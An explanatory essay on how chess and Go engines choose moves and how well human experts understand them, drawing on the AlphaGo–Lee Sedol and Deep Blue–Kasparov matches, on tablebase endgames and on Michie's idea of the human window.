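# Can people understand superhuman game play? Engine moves, human commentary and the checking of machine work

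## How does a game engine choose a move, and what counts as understanding it?

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Given a position, it returns a move and usually a number rating the position. Chess engines overtook the best people in the late 1990s (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997). Go engines did so in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Engines have kept improving since, so anyone who watches two of them play, or uses one to analyse a game, sees moves that no person would reliably find. Whether a person can understand those moves depends on how the engine chooses them and on what we call understanding.

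### From a position to a move

Before any computer could play chess well, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) proposed the basic method for choosing a move in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The machine looks ahead through possible continuations, scores the positions at the end of them with a formula, and works backwards from the scores to a move. Looking ahead is called search, and the score is called the evaluation. Chess programs traditionally give the evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with a plus sign when White stands better.

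Suppose White can either capture a loose pawn or castle, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | Overlooks the threat | +300 | |
| | Traps the capturing piece | −200 | −200 |
| Castle | Develops a knight | +40 | |
| | Challenges the centre | +20 | +20 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest number, so the capture is worth −200 and castling +20. White picks the higher of those two and castles. The +300 doesn't affect the choice, because White would get it only if Black picked the worse reply. This rule of alternating between lowest and highest is called minimax. Averaging the replies would instead favor the capture, at +50 against +30 for castling.

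The engine can skip some work even in a tree this small. If it has already worked out that castling is worth +20, it can drop the capture once it finds the trap, without scoring the other reply, because no score for that reply could make the capture better than castling. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer.

A real game tree soon grows too large to search in full. With 30 legal moves a turn, ten half-moves (five by each side) lead to some 590 trillion positions. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, has been one of the strongest in the world for more than a decade. On the best hardware it can search over 500 million positions a second, but it would still need about two weeks to search all 590 trillion. Its developers put the practical limit of a full search at eight half-moves, maybe ten. To go deeper, even Stockfish, the engine with the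 greatest reputation for brute calculation, relies heavily on rules about what to ignore. It discards most moves that look poor, examines doubtful ones only briefly, and follows forcing ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. By the developers' figures, version 15.1 looked at an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move at a depth of 50, which comes to roughly 640 million positions. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can discard good moves, and Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a plain exhaustive search would have found sooner.

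### Two kinds of engine

For most of its history, Stockfish scored positions with a handwritten formula whose terms stood for things a chess teacher would recognise. Its developers removed the last of that formula in version 16.1. A small neural network now scores each position in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Its judgement of any one position is modest, but it is fast enough for Stockfish to evaluate an enormous number of them.

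AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, searched far fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluated each with a much larger network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero's network has two outputs. For any position, the policy output gives a probability for every legal move, and the value output estimates the result of the game. (People often speak of a policy network and a value network, though the two usually share most of their layers.) Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine with the same design. The version that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines has about 109 million parameters, the numbers that training sets.

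The two outputs steer a procedure with the misleading name of Monte Carlo tree search. It once relied on random play to estimate positions, and in Go it had stalled below professional strength. With a network in place of the random play, the search makes many short trips down the tree. At each position along the way it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

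where, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out for AlphaGo Zero, Q is the average value of the move so far, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of earlier trips through that move. The total counts the trips through all moves from the position, and c is a constant that fixes how much to explore. When a trip arrives at a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and that estimate goes back up the path into the averages. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

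In a position with 100 visits so far and c set at 1.5, a favourite with a policy probability of 50%, an average of 0.55 and 80 visits scores 0.64. A neglected move with a probability of 10%, an average of 0.50 and 4 visits scores 0.80, so the next trip goes there. If the policy network had given that second move only 1%, it would have scored 0.53, and the search would have stayed with the favourite. A move that the network rates as unlikely can still be chosen in the end, but only if the few trips through it go well. Using averages does not bring back the mistake from the pawn example, because the formula picks Black's moves from Black's side, so the visits concentrate on the trap and pull the average for the capture down towards −200.

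Such an engine learns without examples of good human play. It learns by self-play, in which the program plays against itself and trains on the games. In Leela's case, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), tree search picks each move in these games. The policy part then learns to reproduce the search's visit counts, and the value part learns to predict how the game ended. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. Because the policy network is trained on the results of past searches, it can later produce without search a move that took thousands of positions to find early in training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network called BT4 that plays at grandmaster level (grandmaster is the highest title in chess) using only its policy output, without tree search.

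Stockfish and Leela no longer divide neatly into an engine that calculates and an engine that has ideas. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which a strong Leela network had rescored. Stockfish's small, fast network therefore partly copies the judgement of Leela's large, slow one. The two engines are also close in strength. Stockfish 19's release notes describe it as consistently first in engine championships, while *Chessformer* (2026) reports several elite tournaments in which Leela, with a new network, finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish.

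### What the numbers mean

An evaluation of +100 used to mean an advantage worth roughly one pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results, so that +100 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0 means a nearly certain draw, with equal winning chances for both sides otherwise. Those odds apply when Stockfish plays an equally strong copy of itself at a fast pace. They are different for games between two people or between a person and an engine. Engines like AlphaZero evaluate positions directly by expected result, which is often displayed as a percentage.

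Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. The volunteers of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) run engines against each other all year round. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports that the engine PZChessBot had played 2,324 games of Fischer Random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, against opponents rated 129 points lower on average. It scored 67.3%, or about two points out of every three. The formula gives 67.8%, and the close match is unsurprising because the rating is calculated from those same games.

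The gap between engines and people is far wider. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) ranks Magnus Carlsen first among human players in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) records a rating of 3652 for Stockfish in April on CCRL's list for slower games. Taken at face value, the 848-point difference would give Carlsen the equivalent of about three draws in 200 games against Stockfish.

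Engine ratings can't be compared exactly with human ones, because a rating has meaning only within the group of players who produced it, and people hardly ever play rated games against engines. Ratings differ even among CCRL's own lists. Banks shows Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random and 3829 on a list for a different set of starting positions. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to establish a rating on the human scale, because somebody would have to play the engine long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins. Handicaps give a rough idea of the gap between engines and people. In 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played Stockfish 5 in two games with help from an older engine and two with an extra pawn, and lost each pair 1.5 to 0.5. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, which is a good deal weaker than the current program, could break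 even against the human champion on a four-core processor with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

Top engines draw most of their games against each other, which keeps their ratings close together. Stockfish's developers mention a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a clear victory that the rating formula converts to a difference of only 60 points.

### Three tests of understanding

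A grandmaster who says that an engine's move makes sense can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is poor evidence for another.

Saying that a grandmaster understands an engine's move may mean that the grandmaster could have predicted it. This is easy to measure by showing grandmasters a set of positions without the engine's moves and counting how many they guess correctly. But it is a rather weak standard, because a person who has seen thousands of engine games can develop a feel for what the engine will play without knowing why the move is good.

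It may mean that the grandmaster has checked the move and found it good. In the small tree above, checking the move means looking at four positions. For a real move, it can mean playing out the critical lines, running the engine for longer, using a second engine, or, when few enough pieces remain, looking the position up in a complete table of perfect play. Most of these methods show the person that the move is correct but not why.

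Understanding the move may also mean that the grandmaster can explain it, in the demanding sense of giving a reason that helps in a new position. A student can use "The pawn is bait, because the piece that takes it has no way back" in other games, whereas "Castling is worth 220 centipawns more" applies only to the example. Chess teaching has aimed at reasons of the first kind since the nineteenth century, when Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, recommended "reasoning by analogies of positions". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept in a way close to this, as a unit of knowledge that one can pass to somebody else and that then helps them solve a task. In the paper's example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can use that knowledge to pick out birds.

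The tests have no fixed order, so passing one doesn't mean a person would pass the others. A commentator may fail to predict a move but explain it very well ten minutes later, while a player may predict it on instinct without being able to say whether it works. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) make similar distinctions in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, which classifies 84 lines of recent chess research. They record separately whether a study measured the quality of moves, the correctness or usefulness of explanations, and the faithfulness of the reasoning. They found that explanation had been explored much less than evaluation and the choice of moves. They also warn that a strong move alone is not evidence of strategic planning, and that a plausible explanation may be neither correct nor faithful.

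Explanations also differ in faithfulness, a distinction that cuts across the third test. An explanation is faithful if it gives the machine's actual reasons. For an engine that searches, the actual reason is the search tree, so a printout of 640 million positions would be faithful but would help no one. The remark about bait could be excellent advice even if nothing inside the engine corresponds to "bait". That gap matters less to someone who wants to play better chess than to someone who wants to know what the machine will do next.

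### What machines know and people don't

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the subject as two partly overlapping circles, and much of the later work uses this picture. H is what people can represent, and M is what a machine can represent. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both can represent, which in chess probably includes king safety. H−M holds what only people can represent, such as an opponent's nervousness or the name of an opening, which play no part in an engine's self-play training. M−H holds what only the machine can represent, and is the region of interest. In a 2022 talk, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim placed move 37, a famous surprise from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, in M−H and argued for building a shared language to enlarge the overlap. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take this further in *Position*, proposing new words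 for machine concepts that people need to learn.

Neither a drawing nor a rating of 3652 can show that M−H contains anything. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, a new way of reasoning with knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not have yet. If computing power explained everything, engines could beat everyone and M−H could still be empty. Schut and colleagues treat the existence of M−H as a hypothesis to test, and they count the second and third sources together as superhuman knowledge. This definition is generous because it includes unfamiliar combinations of familiar principles, whereas a reader who hears "machine-only knowledge" may well imagine something stranger.

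H is also hard to define. It could mean what one grandmaster knows, what all grandmasters know between them, or what appears in the record of human games. An idea might be missing from that record only because nobody had a reason to play it. Researchers can still test the question by looking inside a network for patterns that human games lack and trying to teach them to strong players, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. If the players then find better moves in positions they have not seen, they have learned something usable from the machine, whether it was wholly new or a new use for old knowledge. If they don't improve, the result is much harder to interpret, because the pattern may not be an idea at all, or the lesson may have failed to convey a real one.

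## How have expert commentators misread machine moves?

Live commentary is a hard test of whether people understand engine moves, because a commentator has a minute or two to say whether a move is good and why, usually with no way of checking. Experts have called good moves bad, and they have also found depth in moves that were poor or accidental. The famous cases come from two matches, Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 win over Kasparov in New York in May 1997 and AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. The popular stories about both matches are often tidier than the first-hand accounts.

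Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In Seoul, White received 7.5 points for moving second, so no game could end in a draw. Michael Redmond, an American, commentated in English on DeepMind's broadcast, and Myungwan Kim did the same for the American Go Association. Both held the top professional rank, 9 dan, and neither could see AlphaGo's evaluation.

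### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. Its stone at move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which gives the opponent a wider strip of territory along the edge.

Some experts dismissed AlphaGo's move as a blunder, as retellings usually say. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the documentary about the match, one speaker calls the move simply bad. David Silver, a lead researcher on AlphaGo, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, that players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. But much of the live reaction was closer to bafflement. Other commentators in the documentary call the move exciting and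 original, and one admits not knowing whether it is good. Cade Metz of *Wired*, excerpted by Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, wrote that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move".

Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and now advised DeepMind. He thought the move odd at first and then beautiful, according to another *Wired* excerpt in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016). AlphaGo's makers understood the move no better than the commentators did. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the colleague narrating the game there was taken aback, and that people there spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

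People often quote odds of one in ten thousand for AlphaGo's move 37. A programmer looked up the figure afterwards, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day. It came from the policy network, which estimated what a strong human player would do because the AlphaGo of 2016, unlike AlphaZero, started by learning from human games. The figure therefore measures how unusual the move was, not how good. The search still chose it because the few lines it explored from that move went well.

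The best evidence that move 37 was good comes from KataGo, a later and independent program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Silver credits the move with winning the game, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, cites expert analysis that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond also thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game. Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), written on the day of the game, lists earlier moves that broke professional habits, including a probe at move 15 that players normally save for much later. In Kierulf's reading, move 37 made that probe work, so commentators who judged the shoulder hit by itself were judging only part of a longer sequence.

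### Why a winning engine gives points away

AlphaGo also puzzled the commentators late in its games with moves that seemed to throw points away, which Go players call slack moves. In game 1, commentators in the documentary announce AlphaGo's first clear mistake, and later there is disbelief when a count of the board puts AlphaGo well ahead.

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, whatever the margin, because its training recorded only who won. Suppose that near the end of a game it can choose between move A, which wins by half a point in 98% of continuations, and move B, which wins by about 12 points in 94%. It would play A, which loses 2 games in 100 rather than 6, but a spectator counting territory would see it throw away more than 11 points.

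People have good reason to prefer B. Alex Irpan, who had worked with the same kind of search and posted his thoughts after each game, pointed out that a human count of the board may be off by a couple of points either way. A player who counts a half-point lead may therefore be behind. Someone who can't estimate a 4% difference in winning chances does well to build a larger lead, since points are usually a sensible substitute for them.

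Irpan went further and took AlphaGo's slack moves for consolidation, in which the engine gives up a few points to make the rest of the game simpler. Some of them probably were. But suppose there is also a move C that wins by 5 points in 98% of continuations, the same share in which A wins by half a point. The engine has no reason to choose C over A, and if it picks A, it gives up 4.5 points and gains nothing. A winning engine's slack move may therefore be close to arbitrary, and commentators who had learned not to call such moves errors could easily look for a purpose that wasn't there.

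During game 2, Thore Graepel of DeepMind explained to the hosts in the commentary room that AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory. He agreed with them that a slow-looking move might be a sign that it was well ahead. People then started to infer AlphaGo's evaluation from its style, taking aggressive moves to mean it was behind and quiet ones to mean it was winning. By game 5, Irpan thought they were relying too much on this inference, since the correlation was real but loose.

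The same rule also produces strange play in lost positions. If a careful move loses by one point 97% of the time and a wild one loses by 30 points 96% of the time, the engine will choose the wild one. Irpan had seen a small version of this in his own tic-tac-toe program. When the program faced two threats and could block only one, it blocked neither and started its own line, which could win only if the opponent failed to finish the game.

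### A brilliant move that may not have worked

AlphaGo had Black again in game 4 and led comfortably until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre of the board. The commentators praised the move at once. Gu Li, one of China's leading professionals, called it divine. Redmond said it was "really brilliant" and had won Lee the game, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and become convinced that the move didn't work.

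Some people noticed this at the time. A strong amateur posted that day in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) that Kim and his co-commentator couldn't make the wedge work against correct play. Later posts identified the correct reply as a black stone at L10, where AlphaGo had played K10. L10 was hard to find, and one contributor noted that another professional, Younggil An, had said he didn't see it while watching. Solomon, another strong amateur in the thread, argued that L10 would have left Lee worse off but that the wedge was still his best move. On that view, calling the wedge "divine" is an exaggeration, but it was a good practical choice in a bad position.

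AlphaGo's error came on the next move, number 79. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had come to "that realisation" only around move 87, meaning that its estimate of its winning chances stayed high for about eight moves after the mistake and then fell sharply. Its policy network had given move 78 less than a one in ten thousand chance of being played, so the search had probably spent little time on the positions that followed. One contributor to the thread suggested that AlphaGo needed longer than its usual minute to reply. Another answered that extra time would hardly have helped if the trouble became visible only eight moves later.

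Lee's success made the wedge look sounder than it was. In the documentary's footage of the review afterwards, somebody reasons that AlphaGo cannot have been winning, because if it had been, it would have had the right answers and won. That argument works only for a player that never errs from a winning position. If L10 was as strong as the analysts thought, AlphaGo had been winning and made a mistake.

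After move 87, AlphaGo played a run of moves that look terrible even to beginners. Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go, could see that one of them was awful. He attributed the moves to a losing engine's preference for long shots, but admitted that nobody could do more than guess at the cause. The professionals took a while to say the moves were bad. In the documentary, one commentator doesn't know what AlphaGo is trying to do, and nobody flatly calls the moves mistakes until later.

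Over the first three games, the commentators had learned to distrust their own objections to AlphaGo's moves, so they hesitated to criticize its moves in the fourth, when their objections were right. The first question at the press conference was about this hesitation. A journalist said that experts had thought the moves senseless but had been reluctant to say so. He asked what would happen if a medical system made a recommendation that looked wrong and doctors assumed it had a larger plan. Hassabis replied that AlphaGo was a prototype and that health care would require stringent testing, but he didn't say how an expert should tell a mistake from a plan.

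### The mistake in game 5

Two days later the commentators faced the same choice, when AlphaGo, playing White, fought for a group of stones in the lower right corner. According to Google, Redmond said move 48 had looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. In the documentary, the DeepMind team worries throughout the game that AlphaGo has misjudged the position. But the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records that Redmond put the loss at about five points, which he did not think fatal.

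DeepMind's later assessment appears in commentaries that Fan Hui wrote with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, using AlphaGo's data. In *Challenge Match*, Fan (2016) places the critical moment at move 58. By then, several live commentaries had spotted a continuation that would have saved White's stones and, in Fan's opinion, decided the game immediately. AlphaGo made a different exchange, and the group died. Fan calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. But AlphaGo's winning chances had "barely changed at all", and he judges that White was by no means behind.

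Fan also explains that the dead stones made White's move 60 work elsewhere on the board. The move would have failed earlier, but White could now bring the stones back to life in the line that used to refute it. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances rose from 56% at move 26 to over 70% by move 68 and 92% by move 144. Lee resigned after 280 moves, about two and a half points behind.

The steady estimate is weaker vindication than it looks. It fits a harmless exchange, but it would also fit an engine that had misjudged the position, and AlphaGo's estimate had been just as steady after move 79 in the game two days before. Move 60 is better evidence, because a person can play through it on a board. Even so, Fan says only that this "may have been the compensation" and concedes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. His verdict is close to what Redmond said live. Those who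 expected another collapse were wrong, and they may have included Lee. Fan thinks the unexpected gain made Lee feel too secure and led to his own move 79, a timid choice where he would have played more boldly nine times out of ten.

### Deep Blue and the suspicion of a hidden hand

The best-known chess example comes from the first game of the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue. In a losing position, one move before its operators resigned, Deep Blue made a rook move with no visible point. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Kasparov's camp concluded the machine must have looked extraordinarily far ahead and found that the natural alternatives lost faster. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told Silver that the move came from a bug. If so, this is a clear example of mistaking an accident for deep calculation. Popular versions add that the bug cost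 Kasparov the match, which goes well beyond Campbell's explanation. Kasparov won that game, and accounts from closer to the time trace his distress to the next one.

Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (2008), in *IBM's Chess Players*, reconstruct the second game of Kasparov's match against Deep Blue from press reports and a book by Leonid Shamkovich and Michael Khodarkovsky, who was in Kasparov's camp. Deep Blue's play puzzled Kasparov and many other experts because it seemed too human for a machine. Kasparov said the computer "showed signs of intelligence". His team demanded the printouts of its calculations, but IBM at first offered to release them only after the match. Newspapers soon carried allegations of cheating.

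Kasparov's suspicion combined the two errors. He rated the moves highly but couldn't believe that calculation had produced them. Nobody has shown that a person intervened during play. IBM's programmers did adjust the machine between games, however, and grandmasters advised them, two in secret. One of the grandmasters, Nick de Firmian, later wrote that he had chosen the opening moves for both of Deep Blue's wins, and that the machine came out of the opening with a large advantage before it had begun to "think". So some of the human quality that Kasparov sensed did come from people, through their work between games rather than the intervention during play that he feared.

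The most serious misreading in either match came at the end of the game. Kasparov resigned at move 46 because he thought his position was hopeless, and experts praised Deep Blue's superior play. Grandmasters later used their own computers to show that the machine's last move was a mistake, which would have let Kasparov force a draw by checking the king forever. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis report the usual explanation, a plausible guess that he assumed a machine with such powers of calculation must have ruled this out. The best player in the world either did not look for the draw or did not find it, though ordinary chess programs soon did.

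### Commentary with an engine alongside

During the AlphaGo match, the commentators knew less about the state of play than DeepMind's technical team, which could see AlphaGo's evaluation. Chouard (2016), in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, describes game 1 from DeepMind's VIP room. The team could see the evaluation, so about three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone around to smiling Google executives. Towards the end, the commentator Redmond was still calling the game "very close" while Hassabis shook his head, and Lee then resigned.

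In game 2, by contrast, the commentators influenced how AlphaGo's own team judged the game. The team could see AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances climb through the second half. But Hassabis said afterwards, in remarks that the British Go Association recorded, that they had not felt confident, because the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning.

That balance has since reversed. Anyone can run an engine stronger than the world champion, and chess broadcasts routinely show an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board that fills with white or black as the engine's evaluation changes. A commentator who can see the bar seldom calls a good move bad for long, because the bar shows the mistake within seconds. The commentator's job is now to find a reason that fits an evaluation they could not have reached themselves.

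Fan's notes on game 5 are an early example of the method. He writes that White's move 40, a jump towards the centre, had "surpassed our imagination" but that everyone agreed it was right once they had seen it. He then explains well how the jump loosely connects four separate areas of the board. A student could use that idea in another game, so it arguably counts as understanding in the demanding sense. His explanation of move 58 is weaker, because he started from a percentage that had not changed and looked for a way to justify it. If the percentage had dropped by 30 points, he could have explained just as fluently why the move was a blunder.

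An evaluation bar stops commentators from dismissing good moves, but it probably also makes it easier to read depth into poor ones. Seeing AlphaGo's own estimate would not have helped Redmond in game 4, because between moves 79 and 87 it still showed Black winning. He might have spent those minutes explaining why. A second, independent engine would have been a better guide, but none of comparable strength existed in March 2016. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raised this problem when it asked whom, besides AlphaGo, anyone could now consult to check the human commentators.

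### How typical are these cases?

The five games in Seoul ran to about a thousand moves, half of them AlphaGo's, and only a handful became famous. Most of the others drew no particular complaint, and the moves that commentators correctly predicted are rarely retold. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that he had found AlphaGo's play in game 1 strong but had seen nothing original in it. He had been expecting its invasion at move 102, which plainly shocked Lee.

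Fan's commentary gives a slightly fairer picture, because it covers a whole game and often compares professional opinion with AlphaGo's analysis. That analysis agreed with the many professionals who wanted a different 21st move from Lee, and with the many commentators who found Lee's 143rd too passive. It contradicted those who thought Lee's 69th went too deep into White's area, and nearly every commentary on how White would have met an alternative to Lee's 43rd. This mixed record is respectable for people judging a stronger player. But Fan chose these comparisons because they were interesting, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate either.

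Hindsight also distorts the record. Because AlphaGo won four of the five games, commentators gave its odd moves the benefit of the doubt and faulted Lee's. If Lee had held on to win game 5, they would probably have called the same move 58 AlphaGo's second great malfunction of the match.

Nobody seems to have systematically studied how accurate live commentary is, which is surprising because such a study would be easy to start. Several commentary teams were recorded covering the same five AlphaGo games without access to an engine. A researcher could log every judgement they made, including the dull and correct ones, and compare each with the evaluation of a modern engine that had no part in the match. The results would show how often experts call good moves bad, how often they praise bad ones, and whether the second error grew more common as AlphaGo kept winning. Close calls would remain in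 doubt because the comparison would still rely on another engine's evaluations.

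## Can people explain moves that are known to be perfect?

When one engine judges another's move, some doubt always remains about whether the move was good. Chess endings with few pieces are an exception, because complete tables called tablebases give the correct result and the best moves for every position. Tablebases now exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. A tablebase move is known to be correct even when it makes no sense to a person, so the only open question is whether anyone can explain why it is best.

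### Working backwards from checkmate

Computers build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which starts from the end of the game. Thomas Ströhlein introduced the method in a 1970 doctoral thesis, and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs later applied it to endings with four and five pieces. The program lists every position in the ending, marks the checkmates, and then looks for positions that lead to marked ones. A long win that Lewis Stiller computed in 1991 ends with a simple example, White's king and rook against a lone king.

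1. Black's king is on a8, White's king on b6 and White's rook on c8. Black is in check with no escape, so the program marks the position as checkmate.
2. Put the rook back on c7, with White to move. White can mate by playing it to c8, so the program marks this position as a win in 1. A single good move is enough for this mark.
3. Now put Black's king on b8, with Black to move. The only legal move is to a8, which leads to the position in step 2. The program marks a position as lost for Black only if every legal move leads to a win for White.
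4. Put White's king on c6, with White to move. By stepping to b6, White reaches the position in step 3, so this is a win in 2.

The program continues until a full pass through the list adds no new marks. Once it has marked Black's wins in the same way, every unmarked position is a draw. If a capture or promotion leads to a different ending, the program takes the result from that ending's table, so researchers build the small tables first.

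To play from the table, White picks the winning move with the lowest number and Black picks the reply with the highest. This is minimax again, but with exact results instead of an engine's estimates. The reason for a tablebase move is always of the same kind, for example that mate takes 261 more moves after this move, and after any other it takes longer or never comes. That explanation is perfectly faithful, but a student could not use it in another ending.

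### The longest wins

Stiller's most famous discovery was a win with rook and knight against two knights, an ending that theorists had regarded as a draw. The win takes 243 moves to reach conversion, when a capture or promotion produces a different ending. In 2000 Thompson and Peter Karrer found that the fastest mate from the same position takes 262 moves. *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) lists both figures. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé followed the seven-piece records in an online diary, first in *Rook handling* (2005) and then in *An ultimate Steel King* (2006). ChessBase (2022) reported the two most recent records in the table.

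| Year | Pieces | Material, besides the kings | Moves | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6 | Rook and knight v two knights | 243 | Conversion |
| 2000 | 6 | Rook and knight v two knights | 262 | Mate |
| 2005 | 7 | Two rooks and knight v two rooks | 290 | Conversion |
| 2006 | 7 | Queen, bishop and knight v queen and bishop | 330 | Conversion |
| 2006 | 7 | Queen and knight v rook, bishop and knight | 517 | Conversion |
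| 2012 | 7 | Queen and pawn v rook, bishop and knight | 549 | Mate |
| 2022 | 8 | An ending without pawns | 584 | Conversion |

The 549-move mate found by a team at Moscow State University is less of an advance on the 517-move win than it looks. White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and the rest is played in the same ending as the earlier record. Marc Bourzutschky, who found the 517-move win with Yakov Konoval, prefers to count moves only to conversion, because preliminary moves like these then can't inflate the total.

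Haworth noticed that the longest mate grew about tenfold with every three extra pieces. On that trend, there was an even chance that eight pieces would produce a mate of 1,200 moves or more. By May 2022 Bourzutschky had solved all the eight-piece endings without pawns and found no mate longer than 584 moves. Most of the endings with pawns were unsolved, so the forecast could still come true.

Ordinary engines can't calculate such wins to the end either. In a position from a 1998 junior championship, Black could force mate in 370 moves, but only by starting with a rook move to a2. ChessBase gave the position to a strong engine with access to six-piece tablebases. Within a minute it chose the right move but rated Black as only slightly better. Someone who relied on that evaluation could easily have concluded that there was no forced win to explain.

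### Playing through a perfect game

Krabbé played through many of these lines and called them "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful" in his 2006 diary. In the 330-move win, White's knight stays on one square for 76 moves. He had earlier written that a grandmaster would understand the 262-move mate no better than somebody who had learned the rules the day before.

In 2014 he tested his own understanding on five positions from the 549-move mate, taken after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves. He couldn't see how anyone could put them in order. All five looked equally far from a win, and Black's pieces seemed, if anything, freer after 400 moves than after 200.

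The test is clever because Krabbé only had to see which way the game was going, not predict or explain a move. Chess explanations normally include at least a general direction, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. In this line Black's king moves between the corners, the edges and the centre, while White's visits all but 12 of the 64 squares. The decisive position comes abruptly after move 508, with Black's king on c5, nowhere near a corner.

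This was one reader's experience of a single line, which is famous for being the longest known. Krabbé didn't give the puzzle to grandmasters, so his remark about beginners is a guess.

The lines also set a harder standard than a player needs to meet, because White has to win as fast as possible. In the 517-move win, Krabbé put an exclamation mark after each move that was the only one to keep the win, and about 60 of White's moves have one. At every other turn, White had at least one other winning move, so a person could depart from many of the table's moves and still be winning. But a move can keep the win without making progress, and a player who only shuffles between won positions will never finish. White still needs a sense of direction, and Krabbé couldn't find one.

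Which move is fastest depends on whether the table counts moves to conversion or moves to mate. At move 243 of Stiller's line, White captures a knight, which is perfect if the aim is conversion, but a rook check would have forced mate one move sooner than the line does. As with AlphaGo's slack moves, some of what looks mysterious may come from the choice of objective rather than any deeper purpose.

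### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, had seen the problem in a much shorter ending. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win with a queen against a rook when Thompson's tablebase was defending. Masters could normally win this ending against any human opponent. The two wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but neither Thompson nor the program, which had no "conceptual interface" in Michie's phrase, could explain them.

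Van Emden and Vellino use this ending in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* to explain what such an interface would require. One way to play it perfectly is to store the whole table of about 4 million entries, which would fill 10,000 printed pages at 400 entries to a page. Anyone could look up a move in it, but nobody would learn from the entry why it was good.

The opposite extreme is a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line to the end. A person can read this program and see that it is correct, but can't carry out the calculation, so Michie called it intelligible to humans but not executable by them. He called the table executable but not intelligible. A representation that is both intelligible and executable lies in what he called the human window.

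Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program that might fit. The first sorts positions into classes by a few recognisable features and gives a move for each class. The second gives each class an intermediate goal, such as confining the enemy king, and searches only as far as that goal.

Goals greatly reduce calculation because each search can stay shallow. Suppose every position offers ten moves and the win takes 12 half-moves. A full search covers a trillion lines. If a player knows two intermediate goals that split the win into three stages of four half-moves, each stage has 10,000 lines, for a total of 30,000. The player also has to remember the two goals and recognise when each applies.

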